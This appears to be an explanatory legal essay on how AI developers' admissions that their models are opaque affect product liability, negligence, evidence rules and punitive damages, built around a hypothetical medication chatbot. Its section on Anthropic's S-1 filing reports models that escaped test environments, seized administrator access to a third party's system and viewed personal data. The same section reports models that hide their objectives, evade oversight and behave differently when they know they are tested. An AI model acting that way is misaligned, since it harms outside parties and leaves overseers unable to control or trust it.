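# Developer admissions of model opacity and their effect on product liability defenses

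## Product liability and why AI models are hard to explain

Product liability is the law that lets a person hurt by a product make its manufacturer or seller pay. It belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which also covers careless driving and medical mistakes. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case, so the rules vary from state to state.

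Product liability law developed around factory goods. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only a seller they had a contract with, so most buyers had no claim against the manufacturer. *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York decision about a car with a defective wheel, removed that limit and let injured people sue manufacturers for negligence. An analysis in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, counts the case as one of several times courts adapted liability to a dangerous new technology, and describes AI as another such technology.

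Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle that a manufacturer should be liable for a defective product even without proof of carelessness. *Products Liability*, an Open Casebook teaching text, credits him with the basic idea of modern product liability law. He argued this partly because an injured customer can hardly identify the cause of a defect when she does not know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does.

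### Negligence, strict liability and the three defects

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff (the person suing) argues that the defendant (the company) failed to take reasonable care. California jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, so the evidence is largely about what the company knew, what it tested, and why it released the product when it did. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm from a defective product even if everyone who worked on it was careful. The Congressional Research Service's overview *Products Liability* also lists claims for breach of warranty and misrepresentation, which depend on what the seller promised or stated.

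Strict liability depends on the word "defective", and the usual starting point for its meaning is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* of 1998. Restatements are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. They do not bind courts, though courts often follow them. This one divides defects into three kinds:

- A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". A ladder that leaves the factory with a cracked rung is an example.
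- A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Every ladder of a model with too narrow a base has this defect.
- A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without them. A ladder that holds only light people, sold with no weight limit on the label, would qualify.

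The word "foreseeable" appears in the definitions of design and warning defects but not in the definition of a manufacturing defect. What the company could have known therefore matters a good deal when a design is bad or a warning is missing, but makes no difference when a ladder has a cracked rung. For this reason, Ramakrishnan describes product liability as a mixture of strict rules and rules close to negligence in substance (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026).

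AI cases mostly fall on the negligence-like side of product liability. Everyone using a given version of a chatbot normally gets the same trained model, so a dangerous tendency in it is more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect, which affects only some units. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks it is probably wrong to call even egregious flaws in a model manufacturing defects. If he is right, nearly every such case will include evidence of what the developer knew and didn't know.

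### What each side has to prove

In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that her account is more likely true than not. What she must prove depends on the claim. Under one standard California instruction on design defects, she must prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that she was harmed, and that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing that harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Other states use different tests for a defective design and leave more of the burden on the plaintiff.

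A plaintiff claiming negligence must show that the company's carelessness caused her injury, not just that the company was careless and its product hurt her. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that offers physically harmful advice after its developer did too little safety testing. The plaintiff has to show that more testing would have prevented her injury, perhaps because the developer would have found the problem and held the model back or added a safeguard. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, argues that developers should face strict liability because the inner workings of AI models are too obscure for plaintiffs to prove this link.

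Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. One of his examples is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A naval hospital had mistakenly told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was unclear whether the excess had caused the disease or the normal dose would have done the same. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan concedes that this version of the rule may be unusually favorable to plaintiffs. He predicts that judges will extend it to AI developers, but he cites no AI case that has done so.

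A defense is a ground for avoiding or reducing the company's liability. In some defenses, the company denies part of the plaintiff's case, for instance by disputing that the product caused the injury. In others, the company has to prove something itself, such as that the user misused the product. A California statute now bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

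Most lawsuits end without a verdict. The company usually files a motion to dismiss early on. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a valid claim, so a company can lose the motion without any finding that it did something wrong. If the case continues, each side can demand the other's documents and question its executives under oath.

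### Whether an AI system is a product

All three kinds of defect apply only to products. If a chatbot is legally a service, like a consultation with an accountant, strict liability does not apply and the plaintiff must rely mainly on negligence. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

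In the best-known ruling on AI, a federal trial judge in Florida held in May 2025 that a chatbot app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app itself, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was brought over the suicide of a teenager who had used the app's role-playing chatbots. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and news came in January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle. Courts have split on other software. A Missouri appeals court has held that the ride-hailing app Lyft is a product, while a California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms are not.

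OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a San Francisco court has grouped twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, partly by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. In its filings there, the company calls ChatGPT a "software based service". It took the same position in Florida, where, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

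According to a second article in the National Law Review, the service label would be "dispositive" if a court accepted it. That seems too strong. The label would end the strict liability claims, but the California judge who refused to call social media platforms products let the negligence claims against them go ahead. Negligence can also cover harm from a model that is stolen from the developer's servers or used only in-house, whereas product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes.

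### Why a trained model is opaque

A model is a mathematical function, which is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. For example, y = 3x + 1 turns 2 into 7. In traditional software, a programmer writes the rule. If a pharmacy's program prints the wrong dose, an engineer can usually trace the error to specific lines of code, and often to the person who wrote them.

Nobody writes the rule inside a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Developers choose its general layout, which fixes how many adjustable numbers it contains and how the computer combines them. The model has billions of these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they start out essentially random. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the model a passage of text and the model predicts the next word. The program compares the prediction with the real next word, then shifts the weights very slightly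 to make the real word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times, over much of the text on the internet. Later stages use smaller collections of examples and scores for good and bad answers, but they also work by adjusting the weights. Ramakrishnan describes the result as "discovered rather than designed". Alex Mallen, a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research, says "you're sort of growing it" in *Behind the Curtain*, a September 2026 Axios article.

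When a user types a question, the computer converts the words into numbers, multiplies them through many layers of weights, and converts the result back into words. The developer can inspect every number in this process but has no way to tell from them why the model gave a particular answer. Information such as the maximum dose of a blood thinner is generally spread over many weights, which also affect answers about cooking or tax. A model is opaque, in the technical sense, when its developer cannot explain how its internal computation produces its outputs.

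Some parts of a chatbot are still understandable. Developers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the user's question, and they often add filters around the model. If a prompt told the model to please the user whatever the consequences, a plaintiff could cite that instruction as a design choice. Ramakrishnan doubts that "design" is the right word for a harmful tendency that is hidden in the weights and that more testing might have exposed.

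Opacity is also different from unpredictability. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well but still cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month. Doctors have prescribed some drugs with well-measured effects for years before anyone knew how they worked. A language model can likewise be opaque and still behave very predictably on ordinary questions.

Traynor's 1944 argument fits AI models awkwardly because he assumed that the manufacturer understood how the product was made and the customer did not. An AI developer knows far more than its customers about how its model was trained and tested, but it may understand little better than they do why the model gave a particular answer.

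### Testing behavior and studying the inside

Developers cannot work out a model's behavior from its weights, so they mostly test it by giving it tasks and watching what it does. This catches common failures but often misses rare ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. The chance of seeing no such answer in n test conversations is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, or about 99 percent for 10,000 conversations. Over 10 million real conversations, though, the developer should expect about ten dangerous answers. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million test conversations without a failure, and the test questions would have to resemble the ones real users ask.

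A developer can improve its odds by focusing its tests on situations where a mistake would do the most harm, but someone has to think of those situations first.

Interpretability research instead studies the computation inside the model. Researchers hope to find, for example, the internal pattern that leads to a bad answer before any user triggers it. Google DeepMind has published a large set of interpretability tools, which it compares to a microscope. Axios reports that every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing. Drug companies have long studied how their own medicines act, which Axios overlooks when it calls the AI companies' work unprecedented in the history of industry. The two kinds of work also depend on each other more as models improve. Evan Hubinger, who leads a group at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods,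 wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was becoming very hard and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

### The medication assistant

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about prescriptions, and 10 million people use it. One user follows its instruction to double a dose and is seriously hurt. Before release, the company had measured the chatbot's average error rate but had never tested for this failure. Before the injury, the chief executive had written publicly that nobody understands how such models reach their answers.

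The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) points out that people may use general chatbots for health purposes even when nobody promotes them for that use. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

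The injured user of the medication assistant could sue for negligence, and also for strict liability if the court accepted that the assistant is a product. To show negligence, she would argue that a company giving advice about medicines should have tested specifically for dangerous doses, and she would need some evidence that such tests would have caught the problem. In its defense, the company would cite the error rate it did measure.

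Both sides could use the chief executive's statement. The injured user's lawyer would argue that the company knew it could not vouch for its product and sold it to 10 million people anyway. The company's lawyer would argue that if nobody understands these models, nobody could have found this fault in advance, and the law should not punish a company for missing it.

Both arguments are incomplete because the chief executive wrote about how models compute their answers, whereas the jury would have to decide about a danger to patients. A company might not know how its model arrives at a dose and still know, from complaints or its own tests, that some doses are wrong.

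## What developers have admitted and what it can prove in court

Real executives have written much the same thing as the medication company's imaginary chief executive. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he told people outside the field that they were right to be alarmed, because "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

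Developers have made four different admissions, and each helps a plaintiff prove something different. They have said that they do not know the mechanism behind a model's behavior, that they cannot fully predict that behavior, that their tests cannot rule out a danger, and that they cannot reliably fix faults they already know about.

### Four kinds of admission

Amodei's essay is mainly about the lack of knowledge of how models work internally. When a model summarizes a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows precisely why it picks one word over another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features", internal patterns that match recognizable concepts, in one medium-sized commercial model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. OpenAI researchers also wrote in 2023 that they did not understand how language models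 work, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told *60 Minutes* that year that people in the field call part of the technology a black box.

In the medication case, this admission would help prove that the company could not have found the bad dose by inspecting the weights. It would not show that the company knew about bad doses, or that the assistant got doses wrong more often than a pharmacist does.

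Amodei also made the second admission, arguing that researchers "cannot meaningfully predict" unintended harmful actions because they cannot see the mechanism. He added that businesses keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because developers cannot fully limit its behavior and a few mistakes could be very harmful. A patient injured by a medical chatbot would want the jury to hear that passage because it links unpredictable behavior to the kind of use that injured her.

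OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a much vaguer statement in September 2026 when he previewed the model GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI, Axios reported. He could have meant lost jobs or cyberattacks as easily as wrong answers, so the remark is weak evidence about any particular injury.

An admission about the limits of testing is often more useful to a plaintiff, because much of a negligence case concerns what the company did before release. Amodei wrote that developers can learn of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, only by finding one in practice. He compared testing a model for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but isn't reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among the limitations of its analysis that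 "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested. Researchers at Anthropic have noted elsewhere that a model may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

The company also defined misalignment, roughly as a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions or ordinary ethics. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company concedes in this definition that misaligned computation "need not be observable" and that fully understanding it may take tools that do not exist yet. A developer that believes this has a reason to test more, add safeguards around the model or release it to fewer people. If the medication company had made the same admission, it could hardly argue that a good average error rate had reassured it.

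A developer that says it cannot reliably fix a fault has also admitted that it knows about the fault. Amodei came close to this when he wrote that developers can put filters on a model, but that there are a huge number of ways to trick it and it is very hard to stop it from revealing dangerous information. This is the admission most like the evidence in an ordinary product case, such as one where a carmaker knew the brakes faded and sold the car anyway. The developer is left to argue that nobody could have built anything safer, or that the benefits justified the risk.

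### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic repeated several of these admissions on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, and securities law requires the document to describe the main risks to the business. Anthropic's risk factors filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

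Many of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to check its own work. According to Mills's (2026) summary of the filing in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, models are becoming harder to monitor as they get better at circumventing oversight, and they may soon work too fast for human reviewers to follow. Anthropic also told investors that its models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that some models have learned to hide their objectives to get around safety techniques, and that the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

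Anthropic also warned that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that its safeguards might not prevent misuse. It wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company also told investors that it could face claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn, and that the law had not settled whether AI systems are products or services. An earlier draft of the filing mentioned possible claims from customers and users over rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). These disclosures don't show that Anthropic knew of a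 defect, since any large company can expect to be sued.

Most of these warnings are about what "could" or "may" happen, but some passages describe things that had already happened. A defense lawyer would call the warnings a list of everything that might go wrong, a reply that doesn't work for past events. Four Anthropic models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The company and an outside partner had meant to switch off web access, but an error left it on. Almazora describes one model that kept working on a task it could not complete, found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

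Mills calls the filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment as a fairly ordinary business problem. For most injured users, the passages on human extinction are the least useful part of the filing. Someone who took the wrong dose, for example, would have more use for the warning that the company may become worse at measuring what its models are doing.

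### Getting the statement before a jury

Jurors hear a statement only if the judge admits it. Federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, and state courts have their own, mostly similar rules. California's rules apply to the suits against OpenAI that the San Francisco court has grouped together. It is uncertain how judges will apply either the federal or the California rules to admissions of opacity.

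The first obstacle is hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Under Rule 801(d)(2), however, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it. The statement need not have been damaging when it was made, and the speaker generally needs no first-hand knowledge. A chief executive's essay can therefore qualify even if he has never examined a model's weights.

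This rule covers a company's statements only when an opponent offers them against it. If Anthropic offered Amodei's essay to prove that nobody understands language models, the essay would be hearsay. The company would normally need a live witness, such as Amodei or an expert, whom the plaintiff's lawyer could cross-examine.

When one side reads out part of a document, Rule 106 still lets the other side require the parts that in fairness belong with it. Anthropic would probably ask for Amodei's account of an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them using interpretability tools. Including that passage would be risky, because the plaintiff would ask whether Anthropic had used the same tools on the model that hurt her.

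The statement must also be relevant, which under Rule 401 means it must make some fact that matters to the case at least slightly more or less likely. An admission that tests miss dangerous behavior would easily meet this standard in the medication case, but a warning to investors about chemical weapons probably would not.

Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair only when the evidence invites jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as fear, and not merely because it hurts the other side. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. That figure might make jurors want to punish Anthropic regardless of what happened to the plaintiff, and it has almost no bearing on drug doses. Amodei's remark about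 mistakes in safety-critical settings relates much more directly to the injury, so it would be harder to exclude.

Under Rule 407, if a company takes a step after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might hesitate to fix things. After its models broke out, Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, according to Almazora. If the owner of the system that the model entered sued in federal court, it generally could not use those steps to prove negligence, but it could use them to show that such precautions were feasible if Anthropic disputed that.

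The protection does not cover a change that the company made after releasing the product but before the plaintiff's injury. Some federal appeals courts have also held that a company's investigation of an accident is not a repair, so a published account of what went wrong may be admitted even when evidence of the repair is excluded. California's version of the rule is more favorable to plaintiffs because it does not apply to strict liability claims, as the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

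### Proving a fact and proving notice

A plaintiff can use a developer's admission in two ways. Suppose an executive writes, "Our assistant sometimes gives dangerous doses." The plaintiff can offer this both as proof that the assistant does so and as proof of notice, meaning that the company knew of the danger, or had reason to know, before she was hurt.

The difference matters most when the speaker is an outsider. A statement offered only for notice isn't hearsay, because it is used to show that the company heard it, whether or not it was true. In a suit against Anthropic, Altman's remark would not count as Anthropic's admission. The plaintiff could still try to offer it as a warning Anthropic had received, if she could show that the right people there had seen it, and the judge could tell jurors to consider it for that purpose only. It would not help her much, because a vague remark by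 a competitor gives far less notice of dangerous doses than one letter from a pharmacist who has seen the assistant recommend them.

The date of a statement also matters more for proving notice than for proving the facts it describes. Amodei's April 2025 essay can help show what Anthropic knew when it released a model in 2026, but it cannot have given Anthropic notice before a 2024 release. It could still help prove that the 2024 model was opaque, because a statement can describe earlier facts. Chatbots complicate this because the company keeps running them after release. A plaintiff could argue that the company should have used what it learned after release to change the chatbot before she used it.

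In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. It later discovered that 133 million conversations with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters, and it raised the February rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The correction is evidence of the real risk in February, but it is not evidence that Anthropic knew of that risk then. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed similar problems. From then on, it had notice that its reviews could miss things.

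In the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". A plaintiff could offer this as later and stronger evidence of notice. The defense would then cite his caveat that nothing in the essay was meant to express certainty or even likelihood.

Whether a statement can be used against the company also depends on the speaker's job. Under the federal rule, an employee's statement can be used if the employee made it while working there and it concerns a matter within the scope of the job. A plaintiff can therefore probably use Amodei's essays against Anthropic, even though he published them on a personal website, as well as Evan Hubinger's remark about how hard it has become to audit models. In California the speaker generally needs authority to speak for the company, so a plaintiff can much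 more safely rely on a chief executive's words than on a researcher's. Former employees no longer speak for the company, although they can testify about what they saw. Courts have already dealt with a chief executive's statements in the cases over what Elon Musk said about Tesla's driver assistance.

Amodei explained that by "we" he meant both Anthropic and the field at large. This broad scope matters little for proving that the mechanism is unknown, because if nobody understands any large model, Anthropic doesn't understand the one that hurt the plaintiff. It matters much more for proving danger, because some models are much safer than others and a general statement about the field can't show which kind the plaintiff used.

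A statement about a named product is far stronger evidence than a general one. In a report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk for that model, but wrote that such a standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models". If the same errors led a later, more capable model to hurt someone, the plaintiff would have written evidence from Anthropic that it knew about problems in the process that failed.

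### When notice supports punitive damages

Ordinary damages compensate the injured person. Punitive damages are extra money meant to punish the defendant and deter others, and the standard for them is much higher. In California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, which is a stricter test than "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct done with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court explained that the defendant must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible. Other states word their tests differently.

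In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the Ford Pinto case, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford. The company's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel system was dangerously weak in rear-end collisions, and managers had decided to delay a fix that would have cost a few dollars per car.

Ford understood the Pinto's problem. A medication company that knew only that its model was opaque would be in a very different position. Its position would be much closer to Ford's if its managers had read complaints about dangerous doses and had a cheap filter ready, but put off installing it until after the launch.

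Releasing a product without understanding it is not always conscious disregard, though a plaintiff might compare it to firing a gun into a house without checking whether anyone is home. The test refers to *probable* dangerous consequences, and an opaque model can still answer nearly every question safely. The plaintiff's argument is stronger when a company has said that its technology is unsuited to a particular use and then sells it for that use. For example, the medication company's chief executive would have trouble explaining why he was selling advice on drug doses if he had written Amodei's passage about safety-critical settings.

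Developers can reply that openness and spending on safety are the opposite of conscious disregard. Anthropic could point to Amodei's 2025 goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. It could also cite its decision, reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), not to release a more powerful internal model. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next major model by more than a month, but this is weaker evidence because the purpose was to strengthen protection against the theft of weights and intellectual property.

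The good-faith reply has some support in case law. In 2019 a California appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to throw out punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson in a suit over talcum powder and ovarian cancer. Scientists still disagreed about the link, and the plaintiff had not shown that the company knew of dangers unknown to the scientific community. An AI developer could make a similar argument about opacity, since the whole field has the same problem. The argument would be harder to make about test results and user complaints that only the developer had seen.

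Safety spending also has to relate to the danger that caused the injury. A large interpretability budget doesn't excuse a company for ignoring complaints about doses, and an essay for the general public is a poor substitute for a warning on the patient's screen. Plaintiffs can also find evidence of motive in the same disclosures. Anthropic told investors that further training pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead, and Mills reports that the company acknowledged that the race to build the best models could conflict with its safety practices. A jury might read these statements as an honest account of a hard choice or as an explanation of why the company would cut corners.

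The US Constitution limits how much the most dramatic admissions can increase an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for conduct unlike the conduct that harmed the plaintiff. It added that few punitive awards should reach ten times the compensation. A patient who won $1 million for her injuries could therefore rarely keep $10 million or more in punitive damages, even if the company's chief executive had written that AI could end humanity.

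## Whether unexplained behavior is foreseeable

A negligent company is liable only for foreseeable harm, meaning the general kind of harm that a reasonable person in its position would have anticipated. For example, a developer that never considered overdoses can still be liable if a careful developer would have.

In the medication case, either side could use the chief executive's statement that nobody understands how such models reach their answers. Which side it helps more depends on at what stage the court considers foreseeability and how broadly it describes the harm.

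### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that US courts may consider foreseeability three times in one negligence case. The judge may consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. The jury then considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless (breach) and whether the injury was closely enough connected to the carelessness (proximate cause).

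The classic case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railroad guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone in her position. Most states still treat foreseeability as part of duty, but Arizona and Wisconsin consider it only at later stages of the analysis. The difference matters to plaintiffs because a no-duty ruling ends the case before a jury hears it.

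At the breach stage, jurors weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the cost of preventing it. Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the medication assistant gives one dangerous answer per million conversations and has 10 million conversations. If one dangerous answer in ten leads to an injury costing $500,000, the expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × $500,000, or $500,000. A filter that prevented 80 percent of these injuries would save $400,000. Under Hand's formula, the company would be careless not to buy the filter at $100,000 but could reasonably decline it at $2 million. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why knowing that some answers will be wrong does not settle whether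 a company was careless. Because the model is opaque, the company cannot calculate P, the probability of injury, from the model's weights and has to estimate it by testing.

A defendant can be careless even if the exact injury was not foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two equally drunk friends drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they took the same risks.

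Proximate cause depends more on what actually happened. Connecticut's highest court asks whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A plaintiff can lose because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected. Courts can also interpret foreseeability broadly. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, an old Pennsylvania case, a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track and into a second crash that injured a passenger. The court treated his injury as foreseeable.

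In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), Florida's supreme court explained that duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable general risk of harm to others, while proximate cause depends on whether the specific injury was foreseeable. A developer's broad admission that its models are unpredictable is therefore most useful to a Florida plaintiff in establishing duty.

### How broadly to describe the harm

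Whether an accident counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how it is described, because almost any accident is foreseeable in broad terms but almost none is in full detail. Three well-known British cases show this. They do not bind American courts, but the same problem comes up in American cases.

In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, and a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned one of them. The workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, but not that a lamp would explode. The House of Lords held that the boy could recover damages because burns were a foreseeable kind of harm, even though the way they happened was not foreseeable.

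The injured man in *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964) lost on rather similar facts. A worker at his factory knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals at about 800 degrees Celsius. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later the heat set off a reaction in the cover, and the liquid erupted over Doughty. Nobody had known the material could react this way. The English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash and found the employer not liable. If the judges had described the harm as burns from hot liquid, Doughty would probably have won.

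The two *Wagon Mound* cases arose from the same fire but had opposite results. In 1951, oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire after sparks from welding at a wharf fell onto floating waste. In 1961, the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard Australian appeals, ruled against the wharf's owner because the trial judge had found that the company in charge of the ship could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The wharf's owner had a reason not to dispute this finding, since its own welders had kept working above the oil.

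The owners of two other ships that burned in the fire did not have this problem, and they offered evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known the oil could catch fire, though only in rare circumstances. The Privy Council ruled in their favor in 1966. Lord Reid reasoned that a sensible person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage when it would be easy and cheap to remove.

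An AI developer that has written that its model might behave in unpredictable and harmful ways is closer to the company in the second *Wagon Mound* case than to Doughty's employer. The developer would prefer the employer's position, because that accident also came from a process nobody understood, but nobody at the factory had written anything similar about the covers beforehand. The developer's lawyers would have to argue that the risk was too small, or too expensive to remove, for a reasonable company to act on it.

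American plaintiffs can cite *In re Kinsman Transit* (1964). A ship broke loose on the Buffalo River and hit another ship. Both drifted into a bridge and blocked the river, which flooded the land upstream. Judge Henry Friendly held that the flooding was closely enough connected to the original carelessness for liability, although nobody would have foreseen that exact sequence, because the damage came from the same physical forces that made care necessary and was of the same general sort that people could expect.

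In the medication case, the patient's lawyer would describe the harm as an overdose caused by wrong advice, which any company selling such a product would expect. The company's lawyer might describe it as an instruction to double one particular drug, which the model gave only because the patient mixed two languages in a question about a missed dose. Under the approach in *Hughes*, the odd wording of the question should not matter.

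### The two arguments, premise by premise

The developer's argument has four steps:

1. A company is negligent only if a reasonable company would have anticipated the harm.
2. To anticipate harm from a model, a company must be able to predict the answer that causes it.
3. Nobody can predict a model's individual answers, because nobody understands how it produces them.
4. No reasonable company would therefore have anticipated this harm.

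According to Abungu, the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee asks how the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if its builders cannot.

A developer can anticipate harm without predicting a particular answer. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year even though it cannot name them. The medication company could similarly have asked its model 50,000 questions about doses and counted the dangerous replies without understanding how the model produced them.

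The company would do better to argue that reasonable tests would have missed the problem. It could support this with records of the tests it ran and expert evidence about how rare the failure was. A company that ran no dose tests can hardly make this argument, because the law considers what it should have known as well as what it did know. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, by Rane, argues that how much anyone can foresee about an AI system depends largely on how carefully its creators have studied it. Rane proposes that courts presume AI behavior is more unpredictable than human behavior. Developers could rebut the presumption with evidence such as independent tests on a representative sample of real uses.

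The plaintiff's argument also has four steps:

1. The developer stated publicly that it could not predict everything its model would do.
2. A company that sells such a model to millions of people knows that some of the unpredicted behavior will be harmful.
3. The plaintiff's injury came from behavior of this kind.
4. The developer therefore foresaw the plaintiff's injury.

A plaintiff who shows that a model's behavior is unpredictable still needs evidence that it could be harmful. For example, nobody can predict which synonym a chatbot will choose in its next sentence, but the choice almost never hurts anyone. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay provides some of this evidence, because he wrote about unintended *harmful* actions.

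A developer's foreseeing that its model would harm someone in some way does not necessarily mean that it foresaw the particular harm that occurred. Similarly, a hospital knows that some patients will catch infections, but that does not prove it foresaw that one patient would catch a rare fungus from a new brand of bandage.

### Whether every harm becomes foreseeable

If a general admission of unpredictability were enough to make an injury foreseeable, a developer that had made one would be treated as having foreseen every overdose, libel and house fire its model caused. Foreseeability would no longer limit that developer's liability. A competitor that had an identical model but had kept quiet could still argue that the same kinds of injury were unforeseeable.

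Several scholars reply that the plaintiff need only show that the category of harm was foreseeable. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability for AI developers, argues in discussing proximate cause that courts applying negligence should hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the possibility of error and the likely kinds of harm are clear even when the exact error is not. His examples of foreseeable harm include wrong analyses and collisions involving autonomous vehicles.

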